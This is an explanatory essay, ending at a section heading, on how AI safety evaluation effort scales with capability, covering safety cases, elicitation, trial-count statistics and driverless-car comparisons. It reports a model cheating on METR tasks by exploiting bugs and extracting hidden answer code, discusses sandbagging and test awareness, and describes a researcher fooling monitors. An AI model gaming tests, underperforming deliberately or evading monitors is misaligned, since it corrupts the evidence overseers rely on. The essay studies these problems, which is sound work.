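# Must evaluation effort grow with model capability, and by how much?

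## Safety claims, tests and the kinds of evaluation effort

AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run tests called evaluations on new models, often before release, and cite the results to argue that a model is safe enough to use. Apollo Research, one of the independent testers, defines evaluation as the systematic measurement of properties of AI systems, including what a system can do. Evaluation effort is the trials, computing power, staff hours, new test tasks, expert attackers and calendar time that this work takes. Some testers think this effort must grow as models become more capable. Whether they are right, and if so how fast it must grow, is an open question.

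METR (2026), another independent tester, ran into this difficulty in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids, more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excluded those runs, the time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counted them as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours.

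METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an independent test relied partly on the developer's own figures. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI R&D abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

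### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a stated bound on the harm that a model will cause in a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a numerical example, in which the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes qualitative claims. It treats Sol and the two smaller models in its family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, holds that OpenAI's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks, and states that none of the three models reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

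A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger protections. A model that falls below it is limited in the harm it can do only if the developer put the threshold in the right place, which is why Buhl and colleagues want developers to justify the threshold as well as the test result. It also matters which threshold a test addresses. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol concerned OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement, which is above "High", so that conclusion does not by itself support the claim in the system card.

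Some safety claims depend on the model's failure rate, which is the probability that one use produces the harmful outcome in question. The tolerable failure rate is the highest rate compatible with the claim, given how often people use the model and how bad a failure is. If a claim allows ten harmful outcomes a year and people use the model a billion times a year, the tolerable failure rate is one in 100 million.

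A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a safety claim holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. In both schemes, test results are evidence, but they are relevant to harm only if an argument connects the two.

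The scope of a safety case affects evaluation effort because the case can stop applying. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the case holds only within a buffer that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Past that buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case, even if the underlying model is the same.

Developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability (an inability argument), that protections stop people from misusing a model that has it (a safeguard argument), or that a model that has it is not disposed to act harmfully (a propensity argument).

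### What the tests measure

These arguments require different tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and the study covered ability, disposition and safeguards separately.

A capability test measures what a model can do. METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do. For this, METR relied heavily on reported incidents and on cases where agents cheated on its tasks, and put little weight on propensity benchmarks. A safeguard test checks whether an attempt at harm would get through. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors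 would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which stood in for a model's written reasoning.

Each kind of test can make a model seem safer than it is. A capability test does so when the model does less than it could, so testers prefer a version without safeguards, such as the one OpenAI gave METR alongside the finished GPT-5.6 Sol. A propensity test does so when the model behaves well because it recognises the test. A safeguard test does so when real attackers are more skilled or more patient than the testers.

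Capability tests usually rely on proxy tasks, because testers cannot ask a model to build a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on the proxy is reassuring only if the ability to do it is necessary for doing the dangerous task. They add that this reassurance also depends on testers having thought of all the relevant routes to harm and drawn out everything the model can do.

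Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model can do when fully elicited. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify their elicitation as sufficient, especially if they have better access to the model than the public does. For harm that a model might do on its own initiative, testers would have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for testers to show that they have done so.

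One obstacle to evaluation is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about the test environment.

The time horizon is a capability measure that METR introduced in March 2025. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR mostly pays skilled people to do each task and times them, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run unattended. Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes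 to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A token budget, the usual measure of compute per trial, is the amount of text a model may process and produce on a task before the tester stops it. If the budget is too small, the tester records a failure for a model that would have succeeded with a larger one. METR checks for this after its runs.

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or by models, for inputs that make a system fail. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around a model's safeguards that works across many harmful requests. If a red team finds nothing, it may not have searched well enough. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) noted that testers had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried, and that users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of release.

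### The parts of evaluation effort

METR's account of a single time-horizon measurement shows roughly where the effort goes. Staff set up access to the model, then use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fix spurious failures. They then run every task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. This should take a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair, and several people review the runs that look like cheating.

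That covers running an existing test. A fuller budget can be written as a simple sum:

E = (N × r × c × k) + B + S

Here N is the number of tasks, r is the number of repeats per task, c is the number of configurations testers try (prompts, tools, scaffolds and model versions), and k is the cost of one run. B is the cost of building new tasks, and S is the cost of expert search, such as red teaming.

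The first four terms multiply. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, so six repeats in one configuration take 1,368 runs. Trying five configurations on the full suite would take 6,840, which is a good reason to do elicitation on a small development set first. The cost per run, k, depends mainly on the token budget and the model's price.

Building test tasks is a separate kind of evaluation effort. Apollo Research estimated that one good suite takes a small team several months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Long tasks take a lot of work before any model is tested on them, because a person who attempts a 16-hour task to provide the human timing may need two working days. Some tasks also require expensive materials. The head of one testing company told Axios, for *The people testing AI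 for danger can't keep up*, that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, and that a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Calendar time has to be counted separately from cost, because spending more reduces only some of it. More machines shorten the runs, but they barely shorten a study in which people have to learn laboratory work. Developers may also give outside testers only days with a model before release.

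Because the parts are separate, they can grow at different rates. Apollo Research estimated that running the tests is often a small fraction of the total effort, perhaps 10%. For example, a round of testing might take 100 units of effort, 10 for runs and 90 for task building and expert search. The total would rise to 190 if the effort per run grew tenfold and nothing else changed, or if building and search doubled and the effort per run stayed the same.

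Now suppose, purely for illustration, that both happen with each new generation of models:

| Generation | Runs | Building and search | Total | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Second | 100 | 180 | 280 | 36% |
| Third | 1,000 | 360 | 1,360 | 74% |

The total grows 2.8-fold and then 4.9-fold, as its growth rate approaches that of its fastest-growing part. The compute bill is a poor guide to the whole effort at the start, but it makes up most of that effort two generations later.

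Evaluation effort can also rise in jumps. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes increasingly demanding assessments. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, the developer may test for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to serious harm. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate much of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model. Two models of nearly equal ability can therefore need very different amounts of testing if one scores just below the older model and the other just above it.

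### The argument for growth

In 2024, Apollo Research gave an early version of the argument that evaluation effort must grow with model capability. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test. Their abilities are also more complex, so each test takes more work, and more depends on the results. Stated in full, the argument has five premises.

1. More able models need stronger claims. If a failure can do more damage, or if more people rely on the model, the tolerable failure rate falls and the number of trials has to rise.
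2. Existing tests lose information as models outgrow them. The end state is saturation, in which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them or bounds their ability. The newsletter Understanding AI explained why METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours: the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and a test needs tasks that the model fails in order to set an upper limit. Replacing such tests raises B.
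3. Each informative trial costs more. Tasks near the limit of an able model's ability are long, and the model processes more text before it succeeds or gives up, so k rises.
4. Failures and abilities become harder to find. The remaining ways round good safeguards are obscure, and a model may show its full ability only in a configuration that nobody has tried, or may hide it. This raises S and c.
5. No cheaper evidence makes up the difference. Other sources of assurance, such as trends across earlier models, better statistics or experience from use, do not replace the extra testing.

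The first four premises concern particular terms of the sum, and a rise in one term could in principle come with a fall in another. The fifth premise is needed to get from "this kind of testing takes more effort" to "the total effort has to grow". METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why. When the direct measurement failed, METR relied on trends and other people's benchmarks, which took very little effort. Whether such evidence is good enough depends on the claim it has to support.

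The "must" in the argument is relative in the same way, because a developer who cannot do more testing can instead make a weaker claim, accept less confidence in it, restrict who uses the model, or hold the model back. Even for a single model, the effort needed depends on the claim the tester wants to make. METR publishes the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, but not 99%. It explains that an accurate 99% figure would need many more tasks, including very short ones for which reliable human timings are hard to get, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

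## How the safety claim changes as models become more able

The first premise of the argument for growth, that more able models need stronger claims, holds for only some kinds of claim. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter how many people ask it to, and the tolerable failure rate is irrelevant. Once the model can help, the developer has to rely on something other than the model's inability to prevent harm, and so has to make a different kind of claim, for which the tolerable failure rate does matter.

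*Safety Cases* (2024) gives an early account of inability, safeguard (which it calls "control") and propensity ("trustworthiness") arguments, and rates how well they would hold up as models improve. Its control arguments include restrictions on a model that might itself misbehave. It gives inability arguments the top rating for practicality and strength but the bottom rating for scalability, because a model that could do half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities as well.

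### Ruling an ability out

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target that could cause serious harm, and picks those that demand the least skill, such as a person without technical training using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles, and measures how well people at different skill levels do on them unaided. If the model cannot raise the untrained person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it probably cannot enable more demanding attacks either, and the developer can skip the tests for them.

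With that shortcut, a developer needs little testing to argue that a weak model is safe. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help someone create a bioweapon. One low score on an easy but necessary task is enough to make the argument. Once the model passes the quiz, the developer needs harder tasks and has to consider more routes to harm.

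The cost depends on how far the model is below the threshold. Write *a* for its measured ability, *g* for the most by which the test could be understating that ability, and *T* for the capability threshold, all on the same scale. The inability argument works if

a + g < T

The allowance *g* has to cover poor elicitation, better prompts and tools that people invent after release, and anything the model learns in use. For a model as weak as GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, almost any estimate of *g* will do. As *a* gets closer to *T*, testers have to estimate both *a* and *g* more precisely.

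Testers need more tasks as a model's score approaches the threshold, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose the threshold is 50% on independent pass-or-fail tasks, and testers want the model's score to be two standard errors below it. With *n* tasks the standard error is at most 0.5/√n, so a margin of *m* needs no more than 1/m² tasks. A margin of 40 percentage points takes 7 tasks, 10 points takes 100, and 2 points takes 2,500.

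Reducing *g*, however, takes more elicitation, not more trials. Goemans and colleagues think the right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker. A limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, while sophisticated ones call for the best known methods, continued until further rounds bring little improvement.

Above the threshold, the inability claim is false, so no amount of testing can support it. But reaching a verdict can again take little effort, because a developer can show that a model has an ability by having it do the tasks. Evaluation takes more effort near the threshold, where the model does too well for evaluators to quickly rule out the ability but not well enough to clearly demonstrate it.

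### Assuming the ability instead

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in that region in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *System card* reports ten kinds of test in this area for Claude Opus 4, including trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring a bioweapon, expert red teaming, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders.

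Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after testing, the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and applied it as a precaution. It adds that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. In the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic wrote that it could not clearly rule out the risks "in the way it was [possible] for every previous model". The company did rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less able model assessed at the same time.

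The policy made this outcome likely. As Anthropic described it, a model needs the stronger protections if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. A developer who finds it too much work to resolve that uncertainty can therefore accept the protections instead. This option is the main counterexample to steady growth in evaluation effort. It did not reduce Anthropic's work immediately, because the company kept evaluating Opus 4 to see whether it could drop the protections.

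By 2026 the assumption had become routine. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it defined in September when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities and puts it under the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Anthropic also treated the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1. OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-5.6 Sol in biology and cybersecurity.

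Much of the work of ruling out capability thresholds now concerns the higher threshold, and it has become harder. In November 2025, under an older version of the policy, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.5 that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". On 9 June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

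Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the test results behind the decision that the model had not reached CB-2. Participants used the model on a demanding scientific task, and in one scenario 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

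These tests take a lot of skilled people's time. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of the CB-2 determination depended on human-intensive evaluations. CB-2 also concerns better-resourced attackers than CB-1, so by the reasoning of Goemans and colleagues it calls for more thorough elicitation. A developer who stops testing at one threshold may therefore need to put more effort into testing at the next.

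Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that the method would catch a step change in advance. He also asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without a value for that threshold, *T*, nobody can work out the margin or how much testing would be enough. The threshold's wording has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but if the new wording is more demanding in practice, it widens the margin without any change in the model.

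Not every release needs a full new assessment, and the most intensive work is concentrated on models that extend the frontier. On 30 June Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, since it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July the company relied on its assessment of Claude Fable 5 when it judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, which was no more capable overall than Fable 5.

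A developer does not always test more when its model is near a threshold. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work if it scored below certain levels on benchmarks, but Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached those levels. The company turned to qualitative impressions and a survey of 18 staff who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on such impressions and a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. A staff survey costs far less than a new set of month-long tasks, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty by promising a sabotage risk report for every model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so that compliance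 with its policy would no longer depend on such close judgments.

### Does this only defer the cost?

Buhl and colleagues described the problem with such a switch in 2024, noting that safeguard and propensity arguments lacked well-established methods and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them. On this view, a developer who assumes that a model has an ability spends less effort on one set of tests but must take on a harder set.

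*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of a safeguard argument. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers try to get useful answers past the protections, and the developer plots how many requests each person fulfils against the hours spent. A separate team tests how easily a banned user can open a new account. The developer extrapolates the combined results and uses them in a model of how long an attack takes and how long would-be attackers are willing to spend on it. The model estimates the additional harm from releasing the system.

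Evaluation continues after release. In their example, the red team keeps searching, and the developer has to correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards the limit. Capability tests also remain necessary, even if the developer assumes the model is dangerous, because the calculation starts from how much risk the model would pose without safeguards.

Propensity arguments are harder still. *Safety Cases* points out that users send far more inputs than testers can try, so a rare and catastrophic failure may first appear in use. Such an argument can also require many claims. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the assessment of misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend, rests on eight main ones. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so an inability claim is still part of the case.

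Safeguard arguments may also stop working above some level of capability when the model is the adversary, because they assume that the red team's attacks are at least as good as any the model could devise. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that this assumption becomes difficult to justify once a system is comparable to human experts at manipulation, which leaves the developer with propensity arguments.

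However, protections may be easier to test than abilities because the developer chooses them. An inability argument has to cover every route to harm the model might open, and Goemans and colleagues end by asking how many evaluation set-ups are enough. A set of protections is finite, and the developer can define its purpose narrowly. For example, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 measures to block universal jailbreaks that would give sustained help with weapons work, not to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. Its automated filters initially covered only biological weapons.

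A red team also has advantages over outside attackers. It knows how the protections work and can refine its attacks more easily, and the developer can fix the weaknesses the team finds. Some results carry over from one model to the next. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer needs to test a given set of identity checks only once.

This reply is persuasive for a specific kind of misuse, provided the developer keeps control of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it without protections), but less so for the safety of the model as a whole. The example by Clymer and colleagues covers novices who follow one route to harm, and it relies partly on the claim that the model cannot create the same class of risk in any other way. The set of protections is bounded, but the developer still has to rule out every route to harm they do not cover. Reusing old protections also has limits.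 Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity because of what the model could do.

### How much attackers will spend

Attackers also have more to gain from a more able model, so they may work harder to get around its protections or draw out its abilities. Testers who want to bound what attackers will achieve then have to search harder too.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that safeguards are clearly adequate if getting round them takes longer than the time the model would save. Suppose that an attack takes 1,000 hours unaided and 800 with the model. The model saves 200 hours, so safeguards that take 250 hours to defeat remove the advantage. If the next model cuts the attack to 300 hours, it saves 700, and the same safeguards are no longer enough. The developer then needs evidence about how safeguards hold up after 700 hours of attempts to defeat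 them, and a red team that gave up after 250 hours has not provided it. In this example, the time saved grows 3.5 times, and the search has to grow in proportion.

That growth has a limit if the attacker's means are fixed. Nobody can save more than the 1,000 hours the attack would have taken, and the novices in the example by Clymer and colleagues have less than $30,000 each. The limit is not firm, however, because a model might let someone complete an attack that they could not have completed in any amount of time. Attackers can also share their work, so once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can get it cheaply. The example therefore includes paying people who report jailbreaks, and buying jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

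It is uncertain how much more effort attackers would put into a better model. Clymer and colleagues would estimate this partly from surveys of experts, not from observed behaviour. Testers may not need to put in as many hours as attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that a bad actor might put in much more effort than a red team, and gives the red team extra advantages to compensate.

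If the attacker is a state, testers may not be able to close the gap by spending more. Goemans and colleagues note that a government might train a model on a private database of software vulnerabilities that the testers cannot obtain. They propose setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that better elicitation by an attacker does not immediately make the model dangerous. This requires no extra testing, but the developer will have to give up the inability argument sooner.

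## How many trials a claim about rare failures needs

Once an inability argument no longer works, testers have to show that the model's failure rate is below the tolerable rate. The most direct way is to run the model many times on inputs like those it will receive in use and count the failures. Simple probability gives the number of runs needed, and engineers worked out the uncomfortable consequences long before language models existed.

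### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a model with failure rate *p* would get through all of them only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is almost exactly −p, so

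n ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

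Even a model whose true failure rate is one tenth of the bound will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. To have a 90% chance of no failures, its rate has to be about 28 times lower than the bound.

If failures do occur, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact because it comes from the binomial distribution itself and not from a bell-curve approximation. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

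Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the one above. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after a clean test is about 3.7/n.) Each failure raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures seen | Trials needed | For a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
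| 0 | 3.0/p | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 105,100 |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 169,600 |

One failure therefore raises the number of trials needed by 58%, provided the testers planned for it. If they intended to stop at 30,000 and continued to 47,400 only because a failure turned up, the model gets two chances to pass, and a model whose failure rate is exactly at the bound passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

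### Where capability comes in

Capability does not appear in this formula. A program that writes limericks and a program that runs a power station need the same 30,000 trials for the same bound. Capability matters because it can change the bound that the developer needs. Let *R* be the total harm the developer accepts over some period, *N* the number of uses in that period, and *S* the harm that one failure does. The tolerable failure rate is

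p = R / (N × S)

and the number of clean trials is

n ≈ 3NS/R

Suppose a developer accepts $1 million of harm a year from a model that people use 10 million times a year, and each failure does $1,000 of damage. The tolerable failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and testing for it takes 30,000 trials. Now suppose a more capable successor is used ten times as often, and people trust it with more important work, so each failure does ten times the damage. If the developer still accepts $1 million of harm a year, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in a million and the test takes 3 million trials, a hundred times as many.

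The same formula gives a quick check on whether a test is practical. R/S is the number of failures the developer accepts, so the number of trials needed is three times the number of uses, divided by the number of accepted failures. A developer who accepts ten failures a year needs 30% as many trials as the model gets uses in that year, and one who accepts fewer than three needs more trials than uses.

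The growth depends on *R* staying fixed, but *R* can change. Society, for example, judges cars by deaths per mile and accepts more total road deaths when people drive more. If a developer promises only that harm *per use* will stay below some level, *R* grows in proportion to *N*, so extra users don't increase the number of trials needed, though greater harm per failure still does. The first premise of the argument for growth is therefore strongest for claims that cap total harm, which is the natural way to state a claim about catastrophes.

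*S* is also an average over very different failures. A developer should tolerate a lower rate of working pathogen recipes than of rude replies, and so would apply the formula to each kind separately. Most of the trials are then needed for the worst kinds, which are usually also the rarest.

### What the trials cost

Prices vary widely between models and tasks. For illustration, assume a chat reply costs one cent and a long agent task, in which the model works for hours with tools, costs $10.

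| Bound on the failure rate | Clean trials | Chat replies | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $3 million | $3 billion |

Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 is trivial for chat replies but very expensive and slow for agent tasks. If each task runs for eight hours, the 30,000 tasks needed take 27 years one after another, or ten days on 1,000 copies of the model.

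A person or a program also has to decide whether each trial was a failure. If an expert needs an hour to check what an agent did on each task, checking 30,000 tasks is more than 15 years' work for one person. Testers can automate the checking, but an automatic checker that misses failures makes the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

Direct testing cannot support claims about catastrophes at any realistic budget. Buhl and colleagues sketched a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of a mass-casualty event. For a system used a billion times a year, that limit allows a failure rate of 1 in 10^16 per use, and testing this directly would take 3 × 10^16 trials without a failure. At one cent per trial, the test would cost $300 trillion.

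### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight-control computers whose probability of failure had to be between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for missions of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for about 10^10 hours between failures, so testers with a single unit should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units the wait is still 114 years, and fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

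Part of this argument does not apply to language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Bounding the failure rate at 10^-7 per reply takes 30 million trials, which cost $300,000 at a cent per reply. But the same rate is a much weaker requirement per reply than per mission. At 10^-7 per reply, a service that gives a billion replies a day would still fail 100 times a day. Butler and Finelli converted their own requirement to a rate per input and got about 3 × 10^-15 for a computer that handles ten inputs a second.

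Finding and fixing faults does not remove the need for long testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, but the total testing time grew 11.7-fold. Testers first find the faults that show up often, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

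Littlewood and Strigini also asked how far failure-free running predicts more of the same. They took an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, in the sense that every rate is equally plausible at the start. After a time t₀ without failure, the observer's probability of a further time *t* without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. By the same reasoning, a model that completes 30,000 trials without a failure has only about a 0.3% chance of completing the next 10 million uses without one. An observer must therefore have already seen about as much failure-free operation as the safety claim requires before expecting that much more.

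Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is unrealistic, since engineers have opinions about what they build. So they worked out what someone would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million. In one of their solutions, the observer has to put that chance at 46% before the test, which raises it only to 50%.

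### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reached much the same conclusion as the aerospace engineers, but their paper cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, as Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

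The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no fatal crashes, and real fleets have them. Detecting with 80% probability that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, and detecting that they are 5% safer takes 215 billion. By the same formula, cars twice as safe as human drivers would need very roughly 1.1 billion. As cars get safer, comparing them with a fixed benchmark therefore takes fewer miles, but measuring their own failure rate takes more. Estimating that rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths however safe the cars are, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and 88 billion for cars ten times safer.

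Google's project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It reports fatal crashes only in combination with serious-injury crashes. Its published figures imply about three crashes in the combined category, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles. That bound also covers fatal crashes, since they are part of the category, but it is too high to show that their rate is below the human rate.

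The evidence is strong for more common harms. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo uses Clopper-Pearson intervals to show that both differences are statistically significant. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of the earlier miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

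These results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and its cities get little or no snow. The totals also pool many software versions, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. A pooled rate can hide exceptions. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

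Waymo also got its miles by carrying passengers. It uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against its crash record. AI developers can collect trials through deployment too, and much faster, since a popular model may get 275 million uses in a day. But they can't count failures as reliably, because someone who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to tell the developer, while federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes.

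### Trials that are not independent or not typical

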